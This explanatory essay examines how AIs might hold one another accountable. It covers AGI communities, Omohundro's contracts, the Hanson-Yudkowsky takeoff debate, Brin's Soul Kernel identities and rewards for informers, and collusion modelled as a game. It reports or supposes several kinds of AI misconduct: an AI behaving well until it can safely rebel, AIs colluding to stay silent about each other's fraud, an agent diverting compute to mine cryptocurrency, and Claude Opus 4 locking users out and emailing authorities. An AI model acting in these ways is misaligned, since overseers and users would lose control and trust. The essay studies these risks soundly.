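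AIs might have a self-interested reason to hold one another to account. A young person has a reason to support laws that protect the old, because she expects to be old herself. An AI does not expect to become human, but it may well expect newer models to overtake it, which could leave it as weak beside them as humans were beside it. Such an AI would have a reason to oppose any rule that let the strong take what the weak own, and it might object to the seizure of human property because its own property could be seized later.

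This gives AIs a motive to protect weaker parties, but they could still protect old machines and exclude people, just as citizens once protected one another and excluded slaves. That would be harder if humans and AIs held property under the same law and used the same courts. A ruling that voided a farmer's title to her land would then threaten the title of every AI that owned land nearby. If the law treated humans separately, AIs could void her title without endangering their own.

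## Equal power among AIs, and what happens if one pulls ahead

A law that protects both the farmer and the AIs is useful only if somebody can enforce it. If an AI ignores the court and keeps the farmer's land, others must be strong enough to make it leave, which they will be only while the AIs are roughly equal in power.

### A community of AGIs that correct one another

As the seventh of their nine measures, Goertzel and Pitt proposed a mutually supportive community of AGIs, whose members would pull back any that went "off the rails". The members need similar ethics, or they would disagree about which had gone wrong. They also need roughly equal power, or the rest could not stop the offender. Goertzel and Pitt add that the community will work better if its members can easily look into one another's minds and understand most of what they find. An AGI planning a fraud might behave perfectly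 until it committed it, but other AGIs that could read its plans could step in earlier.

This last condition favours AGIs that store their knowledge explicitly. The ideal would be something like Cyc, a long-running project that writes knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so one copy could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But Goertzel and Pitt admit that most AGI researchers doubt a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI with a realistic amount of computing power. Their own OpenCog mixed logical statements with patterns more like those in a neural network, and each copy would form new concepts from its own experience. They had designed a mechanism called Psynese to translate one copy's thoughts into another's terms, but had not yet built it. The leading models of 2026 are further from Cyc than OpenCog was, since even their developers can't read their knowledge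 as explicit statements.

Goertzel and Pitt also consider the objection that a community of AGIs is really one AGI with many parts, which would make their proposal just a guess about which design is safest. They answer that the members would deal with people and other software as separate entities. This matters in practice because a customer cheated by one member could complain to another.

### Omohundro's social contracts

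The idea comes from *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk to an AI group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Omohundro looked for social contracts that a mixed population of humans and AIs would enforce themselves. His simplest example is driving on the right. Once everyone does it, nobody gains by driving on the left, so the rule nearly enforces itself. Switching sides takes a whole country acting together, as Sweden did in September 1967.

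Most rules are harder to keep because an individual can gain by breaking them. Omohundro compares the problem to cancer, in which some cells multiply at the body's expense and the immune system has to stop them. Human societies use police and courts for the same purpose. He suggested that AIs monitor one another, enforce the rules in groups, and be able to reveal their source code and goals. He also suggested punishing AIs that fail to punish rule-breakers, which would discourage the AIs in Hall's argument from leaving the policing to others.

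Omohundro also wanted society to limit the maximum power of any individual. Someone has to be strong enough to enforce such a limit, though, so it can preserve parity among AIs but can't restore it once one has become too powerful to restrain.

Goertzel and Pitt describe Omohundro's argument as being about roughly equal agents, but in the talk's abstract he went further and claimed that some weaker AIs could coexist with stronger ones. An AI able to redesign its own body could make itself so complicated that any attacker would waste resources trying to sense it and predict what it would do. He called the resulting stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction". It relies on some problems being much easier to set than to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.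 Mathematicians widely believe that many problems are like this, though they have not proved it.

An abstract from Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's organisation, adds a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman. Suppose two AIs will trade exactly 100 times, and each can gain a little by cheating in any trade. Neither has a reason to be honest in the last trade, because there are no later trades to protect. That leaves neither with a reason to be honest in the 99th, and so on back to the first. But an AI with too little memory to count the trades can't act on this reasoning, so honest dealing can last. Omohundro's slides suggest that each side could use up the other's processing power to keep it limited in this way. That would work worst against an AI with plenty of spare processing power, which is the AI the others have most reason to fear.

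Even if the weaker AIs survive, this gives humans little protection. An AI that can hide from a stronger one can't necessarily stop it from robbing someone else. Humans can't redesign their bodies to confuse an attacker, and their farms and power stations stay where they are. Omohundro also saw that people would need AIs to help design these arrangements, and would first have to find a way to trust those AIs.

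### Whether the others could respond in time

Goertzel and Pitt concede that the community offers no protection against a hard takeoff by one member. They offer a partial answer, that one member of a largely uniform community might find it hard to seize the resources that the others would use against it. They compare the community to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who take without giving, and to Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a central bank. Both keep working as long as most participants follow the rules, and in a very large network one participant is extremely unlikely to be able to take over enough of the others.

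The Bitcoin comparison also shows where this answer fails. Bitcoin's protection depends on honest participants holding most of the computing power, however many of them there are. One participant with more computing power than all the others combined could rewrite recent payments. A community of AGIs has the same weakness if one member can become more powerful than the rest combined.

Two of their other measures are meant to slow that growth. They want an AGI to consult humans and other AGIs while it modifies itself, so its builders would have to give it a strong motive to consult. They accept that it would then improve more slowly than it could alone. An AGI without the motive would therefore outpace those that had it, so the measure protects people only if nearly every builder adopts it. They also recommend building advanced AGI sooner, because the same ideas produce slower progress on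 weaker computers with poorer tools. If they are right, some of this protection has already gone, since computers have improved for another fourteen years.

In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) had already explained why he would not rely on a well-behaved majority of AIs. Such a plan works only if a single bad AI can't cause a global catastrophe. He thought this depended on the nature of intelligence, and that people had no more choice about it than about the speed of light. He worried about a first-mover effect, in which the first mind to cross some threshold determines what happens to everyone. His main example is humans, who ended up with all the technology even though chimpanzees were only slightly behind in evolutionary terms.

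He also doubted that people could solve the problem by building AIs that choose not to grow past a fixed point. If those AIs can neither defeat an unlimited AI nor prevent anyone from building one, somebody will eventually build one, and the limited AIs will make no difference. The same objection applies to Omohundro's cap on individual power.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sharp jump in intelligence was, though he thought it more likely than not. He argued for preparing for it because a carefully designed Friendly AI would still be useful if progress were slow, while a plan that assumed slow progress would fail disastrously if progress were fast. This is a good reason to take hard takeoff seriously even if it is improbable, but a weaker reason to prefer his plan to a community of AGIs. Preparing for the worst helps only if the preparation can succeed, and Goertzel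 and Pitt doubted that anyone could produce the guarantee he wanted.

### The debate about whether improvements spread

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who had commented on Brin's draft, argued with Yudkowsky about hard takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Much of the argument was about whether one AI's improvements would stay with that AI or spread to the others.

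Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

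Hanson also wrote that the best competitor gets further ahead when early wins make later ones easier or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. The lead shrinks when competitors learn one another's methods, share technical standards or need one another as suppliers. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had become easier to copy, which he found encouraging.

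Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He put particular weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, which he thought explained why humans had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and even copies of the same program would then need a special language to exchange their thoughts. AIs with different designs would find this harder still. He thought an AI could usually improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI.

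In the community of AGIs, members with nearly identical designs could inspect one another and pass on improvements, which would help keep them equally powerful. But they would also be more likely to share the same faults and so miss them. Very different members would be better at catching one another's mistakes, as Brin hopes, but would find it harder to read one another's minds or keep up with one another.

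Some of the obstacles to sharing that Yudkowsky described have weakened since 2008. AIs in 2026 learn largely from human writing, so one can read another's research report or run its program. But a company that trains a better model usually keeps the model's weights private, so the leaks Hanson described spread ideas faster than they spread finished models.

Hanson also expected very fast growth. He guessed that an economy run by machines might double every week to every month, but he thought the gains would spread across many owners and traders. Yudkowsky replied that humans would be left behind even if the AIs were equal in power, because human brains can't take in the improvements that AIs sell to one another, which makes humanity like a country where nobody can invest.

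Yudkowsky warned against counting on having time to react. He gave the example of a mass of plutonium in which each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 more, so that the number of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second. He used it to show how a process much faster than human thought can leave people no chance to intervene. The example can't show that AI improvement works this way, and Hanson objected that economists had not tested the kind of growth model Yudkowsky relied on.

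### How long parity lasts

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much time the others might have. Ten AIs start with one unit of power each. Nine of them double in power every 12 months, and the tenth doubles every *a* months.

After *t* months, each of the nine has 2^(t/12) units, so together they have 9 × 2^(t/12). The tenth has 2^(t/a). The tenth draws level with the other nine combined when

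2^(t/a) = 9 × 2^(t/12).

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

t(1/a − 1/12) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

Replacing log₂ 9 with log₂ 2 gives the time at which the tenth becomes twice as strong as any one rival, and replacing it with log₂ 5 gives the time at which it becomes stronger than five of them together.

| The tenth AI doubles every | Twice as strong as any rival after | Stronger than five rivals combined after | Stronger than all nine combined after |
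|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 27.9 months | 38.0 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 9.3 months | 12.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.1 months | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |

The others have to notice the problem, agree on what to do and act within the time in the last column, or within the time in the column to its left if only five of the nine are willing to act. At a doubling time of one month, they have at most 3.5 months, which is short. The Australian public learned of the Medicare breach 98 days after it happened, and a delay that long would use up nearly all of the 3.5 months before anyone outside could respond.

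In the model, increasing the number of AIs from ten to a hundred only about doubles the time available, to 7.2 months for an AI that doubles its power every month. The AI pulling ahead would have to outgrow 99 rivals combined, which takes about 6.63 doublings (log₂ 99) relative to them.

Parity depends on the difference between the AIs' growth rates. If all ten AIs doubled every month, parity would last indefinitely, as in Hanson's picture, though people would struggle to follow what was happening.

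Yudkowsky feared growth that speeds itself up, which would leave even less warning. Suppose the tenth AI takes six months to double the first time, three months the second, then six weeks, and so on. After nine months it has four units, about a quarter as much as the other nine combined. Roughly ten weeks later it has passed them. No real system could keep this up for long, but five doublings would be enough to overtake the others.

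The model can also include Hanson's leaks. Suppose the other nine can copy whatever the tenth had *L* months earlier. In the long run the tenth stays ahead of each rival by a fixed ratio, 2^(L/a), where *a* is its doubling time in months. It outweighs all nine together only if that ratio is above 9, which happens when *L* is more than about 3.17 times *a*. If the leader doubles every three months, the nine together can still match it by copying it within about nine and a half months. If it doubles every month, they have to copy it within a little over three months.

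The model treats power as a single quantity and assumes that the bigger total wins, which isn't always true in real conflicts. Yudkowsky noted in his 2006 chapter that humans beat lions by inventing other ways to fight, without ever matching their claws. An AI might likewise become dangerous well before it was more powerful than the rest, if it found a kind of attack they couldn't defend against. Conversely, nine AIs that controlled the leader's electricity supply could stop it long after it had become the strongest.

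### Whether a balance of power would deter an AI

An AI that expects to lose may never attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less threatening because it is less likely to succeed and therefore has less motive to try. In the earlier example of an AI that could break away to gain 1,000 units instead of 100, parity could keep its chance of success below the 10 percent needed to make breaking away worthwhile.

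Shulman also suggested building AIs whose demands people can easily satisfy. Suppose an AI has no use for more than 150 units. If it gets 100 by cooperating and nothing if a rebellion fails, rebelling is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than two in three. Preventing rebellion would then depend much less on parity, but builders would have to know how to give an AI modest wants and keep them from growing.

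Deterrence works less well if the balance of power is changing. In the model, an AI whose power doubles every three months would be foolish to rebel after four months, when it has less than a quarter of its rivals' combined power. But it could obey the rules for another nine months and then rebel, and its rivals would see only good behavior while they could still stop it.

Brin's mechanism penalises errors and abuses, so it has trouble with an AI that is merely growing, which has committed neither. A community that wanted to preserve parity would need to act against excessive growth itself, much as competition authorities can block a merger between companies that have broken no law. Yudkowsky mentioned this kind of trust-busting in the debate and noted that it depends on how well and how fast the others can monitor and enforce. The rule would have to bind all the AIs, including those that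 imposed it, and each would have a reason to want an exception for itself.

Countries face a similar problem. Shulman (2011) observed that a state slightly behind in military drones can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones, so a small lead does not upset the balance. He thought an AI arms race might instead be winner-take-all. He also thought states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate and to verify compliance. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a future shaped by one dominant superintelligence "unipolar" and one shaped by several "multipolar". It treats the likelihood of each as an open question.

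### Companies' models and running systems

Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others looks encouraging for rough parity. But their public models do not fully show how evenly matched they are, because a company may have newer models it has not released, as Anthropic did in 2026.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. If one AI grew 1.9 times as fast as nine others that doubled every 12 months, it would outweigh the nine combined after about 42 months. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 76 and 21 months. This is a rough estimate, because test scores don't measure power, and METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with its rivals, which may have sped up as well. Still, the result is closer to the slow end of the table than to the fast end, and it leaves others time to respond if they can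 see what is happening.

Two models with identical test scores may not be equally powerful in use. One company might run 10,000 copies of its model on its own research, while another can spare computers for only 1,000 because it sells the rest of its capacity to customers. The first company could also run its copies faster, or give them tools and accounts that the second withholds. Rough parity therefore depends on hardware and permissions as much as on the model.

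Yudkowsky argued in the debate that these advantages are not interchangeable. He said that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred could do in a century, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large. A company with many copies of a modest model might therefore lose to one with a few copies of a better model. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was too quick to single out speed, since companies that hire researchers also weigh salary and experience. Either way, no single score can show that two companies' systems are evenly matched.

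Spreading the hardware would help maintain parity. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. The benefit depends on who controls the machines. Data centres in ten countries do little for parity if one company owns them all, and the company can cut off customers who use its models over the internet.

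Parity also depends on what counts as one AI. Goertzel and Pitt hoped to run OpenCog across many volunteers' computers, and they acknowledged that the line between an individual and a community might then disappear. Ten thousand copies of one model working toward the same goal could together have more power than nine rival AIs, while looking to everyone else like ten thousand separate members of the community.

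## Named AIs rewarded for reporting one another

If ten thousand copies of one model can pass for ten thousand members of a community, nobody can tell who belongs to it. Brin addressed this problem in his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that an AI can be held accountable only if others can tell where it begins and ends, so people should decide what form AIs ought to take before debating how to control them. He thinks nearly everyone assumes one of three forms, all of which he rejects.

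Some people assume that a few owners, such as Microsoft, Google or the Chinese government, will keep running the powerful AIs. Brin compares these owners to feudal lords in castles. Others expect AIs to copy themselves throughout the internet, which he likens to chaos and to the 1958 horror film *The Blob*. Still others expect AIs to merge into a single ruler like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. Brin complains in *Contemplating life* (2024) that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, assumed all three in one interview. Schmidt trusted well-run Western companies to behave, expected millions of agents to start working together, and wanted limits on their spread.

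Brin's historical comparisons are a little loose. Feudal lords answered to almost nobody, while a company that owns a powerful AI still has to deal with courts, regulators and competitors. Brin replies that regulators are very slow and will soon be unable to follow what AIs do. He draws a better argument from Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who asked how anyone could give such AIs the vote. A bank's AI would vote as the bank wished, and an AI that could copy itself without limit could outvote everybody. The objection matters to Brin because in 2009 he had hoped to win AIs over by making them citizens.

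### A name and a home address

Brin's alternative is individuation, which would let each AI say "I am me." Each would have a true name, a term Brin takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, and an address in the physical world.

A name in the form of a code is easy to forge. Brin considers recording names on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep so that none can quietly change it. But its security rests on human theories, and a cleverer AI might find a way around them. He therefore proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware memory in a particular computer, while the rest of the AI could run anywhere. The kernel would identify the AI as a driver's licence identifies a person.

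Before dealing with an AI, a bank would "ping" (query) its kernel to confirm that the program asking for business belonged to that AI. Weaker AIs would not need a kernel, but a stronger AI with one would have to vouch for them.

Brin would give AIs a reason to look for misconduct by rewarding informers with computing power and possibly physical resources. In a 2023 interview on the podcast If/When, he imagined paying an AI one quadrillion clock cycles on a supercomputer for finding a program that was plotting against humans. A single processor core running at three billion cycles a second would use that many in about four days, so the figure is only an illustration. He also said that without a sense of individuality, programs would have no motive to become humanity's protectors.

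People, institutions and friendly AIs would enforce the scheme by pinging for a kernel and refusing to deal with any AI that had none. Brin thinks this habit could spread much faster than legislation.

He has since explained why he prefers rewards to confinement. In May 2026 Brin discussed a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single disconnected server and vanishes when unplugged. He argued that isolating AIs gives them an incentive to escape, and that those that succeed will be the ancestors of all later AIs. In his comments on a machine-written review, *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) adds that mutual accountability can work only if people copy nature's methods of individuation and selective reproduction. Presumably AIs with good records would leave more successors than others. He would also have the top AIs criticise one another's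 worthiness before they earn the right to call themselves "I".

### One fraud from start to finish

Suppose an AI called Alder handles payments for online shops and keeps its kernel in a data centre in Frankfurt. Each shop pinged the kernel before hiring Alder. Alder then starts adding forty cents to one order in fifty and sends the money to an account it controls.

Another AI, Birch, works for a bank whose customers use these shops. It compares their receipts with their payments and finds the extra charges. Birch has an incentive to check because it may earn a reward and win some of Alder's business, and its job gives it access to the bank's records. Brin wants AIs to go "sniffing at each other's operations and schemes", but he does not say which records an AI may open without such a job.

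Birch then denounces the fraud. The kernel lets Birch accuse Alder by name instead of reporting that some unidentified program is taking money. Brin does not specify who should receive the accusation, which could go to a court, the shops or a public register.

Brin says a hearing should follow, with some form of due process, but he does not design one. He says he is not a being who can apply the scales of justice to gods, and that he "won't define the courtroom or cop procedures for cybernetic immortals."

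If the hearing goes against Alder, it could lose its kernel. It would then have to find another host that the public trusts or offer a new, plausibly better version of itself. Otherwise it would become an outlaw that no respectable business would deal with. Brin mentions lawsuits, so the customers might get their money back, but he doesn't say what a court could take from an AI that owns nothing. Birch receives its computing time, though the article does not identify who provides it.

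Taking forty cents under false pretences is theft under any legal system. It would be harder to judge Alder if it charged honestly but learned when shoppers are tired and showed them more expensive goods at that hour. Brin says nobody has to define bad behaviour in advance, and that the definition could change over time as long as humans had some say in it. This lets the scheme deal with tricks no regulator has thought of. It also means that Alder can't know beforehand whether it is breaking a rule, and that Birch has little reason not to try an accusation. Human judges also decide case by case whether someone was negligent, but they have earlier rulings to guide them and higher courts to correct them.

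### Copies, mergers and forged names

Suppose Alder runs a thousand copies of itself, all registered to the Frankfurt kernel, and one copy steals. Brin's scheme handles this fairly well, because Alder as a whole would answer for the theft, much as a company answers for its employees. But a ping doesn't reveal how many copies there are, so nobody can tell from it that Alder is becoming stronger than its rivals.

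If Alder saw that Birch's accusation was likely to succeed, it could also transfer its money, memory and customers to a newly registered AI, Cedar, and leave an empty shell for the court to punish, as people do with companies. A court could prevent this if every new AI had to carry a record of which AI created it. Brin comes close to such a rule when he says that creators should take responsibility for their creations, but he is talking about vouching for weaker AIs. His provision for a condemned AI to return as an improved version also needs somebody to decide whether it has improved.

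Goertzel raised further problems in a 2024 conversation with Brin on the Mindplex podcast. Ten thousand AIs could fuse into one mind, which ten thousand people cannot do, so most of the AIs would have to want to stay separate. A rich AI could also build a factory and produce a billion robots, each with its own hardware, that all voted as it wished.

Brin replied, as he had argued in 2009, that a mind without critics can't correct its delusions, but two AIs might still merge to gain power. He took the factory more seriously, and said humans should keep control of electricity, chips and computing time for another 20 to 30 years. Goertzel answered that there was no unified "us" to do this, since groups of humans were trying to kill each other.

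They also disagreed about the kernel. Goertzel preferred a cryptographic identity to a physical object that an army or an intelligence agency could seize. Brin agreed that this might work and called his own idea very tentative, but he wanted to be able to say "I know where her chip is" about a rogue AI.

In practice a kernel would need both a secret key and a physical home. The bank's query and the kernel's reply travel over a network, so the kernel would have to prove its identity with the key, and a thief who copied the key could answer in its place. If something goes wrong, inspectors can go to the machine that houses the kernel, examine it and switch it off.

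The address also gives power to whoever owns the computer. Brin says an AI could lose its kernel if the owner disowned it. Birch could therefore lose its identity by reporting its own host for fraud. This is uncomfortably close to the castles that Brin rejects. A law could forbid hosts to evict an AI while its complaint was pending, as some laws protect employees who report their employers, but Brin hoped to depend less on laws.

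A reader of Brin's blog raised a more basic objection in May 2026. The reader doubted that an AI is an individual in the sense Brin's solutions require, because it usually runs on somebody else's hardware, while a person runs on her own.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Researchers have been designing identifiers for AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending emails or buying things. Most of their designs begin with a unit smaller and shorter-lived than Brin's individual. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. It compares this with the ID of a particular Boeing 747, which identifies one aircraft and can also lead to information about others of the same type. According to the paper, IDs are most worthwhile where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

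*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains how an identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. Responsibility then falls mainly on people and companies. Unlike a ten-minute chat session, a user has a reputation to protect, and a court can already fine them. While humans own and direct AI agents, this approach seems more useful than Brin's plan. But Brin is thinking of a later period, and in his 2026 notes he says the question is how AIs can hold one another accountable after companies and governments have lost control.

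*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) comes closer to what he needs. A long-lived agent would keep one ID through restarts as long as its core attributes and memory persisted. Clones would have distinct IDs, and an agent's sub-agents would carry a verifiable link to it. That link would connect Cedar to Alder if Alder created Cedar openly, but not if Alder paid a person to set Cedar up.

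*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an ID lets people act against the particular agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict one program without affecting the rest. It also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. The paper notes that a website that expects only agents can demand an ID from every visitor, but one that also serves ordinary software can't easily do so, because ordinary programs have no IDs and it may not be feasible to give them any. This is a problem for Brin's plan to refuse business to unverified AIs, because an AI without a kernel could pose as ordinary software.

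Parts of such a system already exist. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The client number that a web login service assigns to a program can serve as a local identifier. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, each agent publishes a card listing its name, skills and web address, but the operator writes the card. Brin's plan needs a global identifier with a shared record of conduct attached.

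Goertzel saw no technical obstacle to this in 2024. He compared it with the "know your customer" rules that require financial firms to verify their clients' identities, and expected adoption to be the hard part. American businesses won't accept Iranian or North Korean IDs, for example. Refusing to hire unverified AIs also has a free-rider problem. A shop may hire one if it is half the price, because the shop's customers bear much of the risk.

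Brin seems to have moved toward compulsion. In 2023 he relied mainly on refusal, and in 2024 he thought regulation could help get it started. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a summary of an interview about his book, reports that he wants to require every agent to have a unique digital licence.

### Paying for accusations

Birch may be unsure whether Alder is stealing or merely has a bug. Let *p* be Birch's estimate of the chance that a hearing would uphold its accusation, *R* the reward if it does, and *F* the penalty for an accusation that fails. Accusing Alder pays when

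pR > (1 − p)F,

which is the same as p > F/(R + F).

Brin proposes a reward for successful accusations but no penalty for failed ones. With *F* at zero, any accusation with some chance of success is worth making. If the penalty equals the reward, Birch should accuse only when it thinks success is more likely than not. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should be at least 90 percent sure.

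Brin described something like this penalty in a remark about politics in the *Mindplex* conversation. He said that demanding a wager works well against people who spread false claims, because they back off once money is at stake. A similar rule could require an AI to stake some of its computing time on each accusation. But a large stake would discourage AIs with little computing time from accusing those with more, which is a problem for a scheme meant to restrain the powerful.

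The formula also assumes that the court decides correctly. If Birch can forge Alder's records well enough to convince a court, a penalty for a failed accusation won't deter it. Birch could even set up a small AI, have it commit a fraud, and collect the reward for exposing it. Investigators could catch this trick if the small AI needed someone to vouch for it and share its punishment.

Honest mistakes would cause trouble too. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and Birch's checks flag 99 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the honest payments. Out of a million payments, Birch would flag 990 frauds and 9,990 honest payments. Only about one in eleven flagged payments would be fraudulent, so Birch would need to investigate much further before accusing anybody.

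The rewards also need a source of funding. Brin compares them with those for human whistleblowers. In the United States, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. Birch could likewise be paid from the money Alder stole. But Brin also wants AIs to stop harm before it happens, and a plot that fails produces no money to share. Humans could provide the rewards in those cases while they controlled the chips and electricity. After that, the AIs would have to provide them, and Brin wants the scheme to keep working long after human regulators have fallen behind.

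Rewarding AIs with computing power could also undermine the rough parity that the scheme depends on. Suppose each successful case made an AI 10 percent stronger. After 24 cases, it would be stronger than nine rivals combined if they had started equal to it and gained nothing since. A fixed amount of computing time, like the quadrillion cycles, would be safer than permanent hardware, though an AI could still use the time to improve itself.

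An AI may also have easier ways to get computing power than earning it. Brin's post of May 2026 mentions an agent affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba that, without being instructed to, diverted computing resources from its training to mine cryptocurrency. And if the AI runs on a company's machines, the company may keep the reward. Companies would still have a reason to use their AIs to expose rivals' misconduct, but the AIs themselves would have little stake in the system.

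### Who could judge

A human court could probably try Alder. The judge would not need to understand how Alder worked to see that customers had paid more than their receipts showed. A charge of plotting would be much harder to try, because the evidence might be millions of messages between programs, or calculations that no person could follow.

In a 2000 essay on what he calls disputation arenas, the closest he comes to a courtroom, Brin suggests televised debates in which each party questions the other and an expert panel judges how specific the answers are. He would choose speakers for their ability to restate their opponents' position accurately. People can sometimes judge whether an answer is specific or a restatement is accurate without mastering the subject. A juror who doesn't understand accounting may still notice that a witness keeps avoiding the question.

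The arenas have a larger role in *AIlien Minds*. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) published a summary of the book, written by Anthropic's Claude after reading it, and called the summary accurate. According to the summary, the final chapter proposes using arenas to test both AI systems and plans for governing them. A contest could end in a clear victory, a compromise or a productive stalemate. A stalemate may be useful in a policy debate, but a court trying Alder has to decide whether Alder keeps its kernel.

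This kind of judging works less well when one side argues much better than the other. A very capable AI might give specific, responsive answers that were false, and the human panel would depend on the opposing AI to show why. If no opponent of similar ability wanted to help, the panel could do little. AI judges could understand the evidence, but many would be competitors of the accused and would gain from a conviction.

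Brin's short essay *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (January 2026) criticises kill switches, coercive programming and attempts to teach AIs ethics when their training data are full of counterexamples, but it does not cover how a dispute between AIs would end.

### Models that reported their users

Some existing models have reported wrongdoing without a reputation to protect or a reward to earn. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model.

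According to the card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this happened when the model's users were engaged in serious wrongdoing, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". It would then frequently take very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company and found data suggesting fraud in a clinical trial's safety results. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* reports that Claude emailed its findings to the US Food and Drug Administration and copied the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica.

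Accounts of this test differ on how far the model acted unprompted. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* calls the prompts vague and says that nobody told the model to contact regulators. But Radical Compliance quotes an instruction to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. This encouraged Claude to take steps like writing to the regulator, though it did not tell Claude to do so. A test with a neutral instruction would better show what a model does on its own.

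According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*, Anthropic's card says that earlier models had shown similar behaviour less readily, and that such reporting might be appropriate in principle. It warns that the model could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, and advises caution with instructions of this kind. The warning describes bold action as frequent but does not give a percentage or estimate how often the model would accuse an innocent user. That rate matters because, as in Birch's case, even a small error rate among honest users could produce more false reports than true ones.

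These results weaken Brin's claim that programs need a sense of individuality before they have a motive to protect people. Claude had no kernel and nobody offered it computing time, yet its training and instructions seem to have been enough to make it report. But builders can also train a model not to report, and the backlash suggests that many customers would prefer that. A reward for an AI would have to outweigh the wishes of the company that trains it and the customers who pay for it.

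The drug company test also differs from Birch's situation because Claude reported humans, whose records it could read and who could offer it nothing in return for staying silent. Birch would have to report another AI, perhaps one that ran on the same model and could stay silent about Birch next time.

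## AIs that cover for one another instead of reporting

Suppose Birch has been cheating too. It rounds its bank's fees up by a cent and keeps the difference, and Alder's payment records show it. Birch can still report Alder over the extra forty cents, but Alder will then report Birch. If they collude by staying quiet about each other, both keep their money and their customers go on paying.

Collusion uses the same abilities as honest cooperation. If Alder and Birch pooled their records to catch a third AI that was robbing both sets of customers, they would also have to exchange information, keep promises and trust each other. If builders tried to prevent collusion by making AIs bad at cooperating, they would lose these joint investigations too.

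Copies of one system can also fail to report each other without any deal. If Alder and Birch run on a model that doesn't recognise rounding up as theft, neither will report it. A larger reward might break up a deal, but it won't help either of them recognise the theft.

### A game about reporting

The table gives invented payoffs for the choice Alder and Birch face. Each number is what an AI gets from the choice on the left.

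| | The other AI stays silent | The other AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | −5 |
| Report | 3 | −1 |

If both AIs stay silent, each keeps its takings. If only one reports, it also earns a reward, while the other loses heavily. If both report, each gets a lighter penalty for having helped.

When neither AI can see how the other decides, each does better by reporting. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays silent, and −1 instead of −5 if the other reports. So both report, and Brin's scheme works. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both AIs would prefer joint silence, but customers are better off when both report.

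The outcome can change if the players are programs that can read each other. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that can compare its own text with the other's before it chooses. This is possible because a computer can read a program as a file as well as run it. In the reporting game, his rule becomes "stay silent if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise report".

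If Alder and Birch both use this rule, the texts match, so both stay silent and each gets 2. If Birch switches to a different program to try to be the only one reporting, the texts no longer match, so Alder reports and Birch gets at most −1. Neither AI gains by dropping the rule, so the silence is stable. Tennenholtz proved that this holds in any prisoner's dilemma.

Raising the reward for a lone reporter from 3 to 300 would make no difference, because Alder would see that Birch's program had changed and report too. But if both got 2.5 instead of −1 for reporting, Birch would do better by switching to a program that reports, and the silence would end. Competition authorities use a related method when they spare a company that confesses to price fixing. However, if two AIs gained more by reporting each other than by getting away with fraud, they would also have a reason to commit small frauds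 and then turn each other in.

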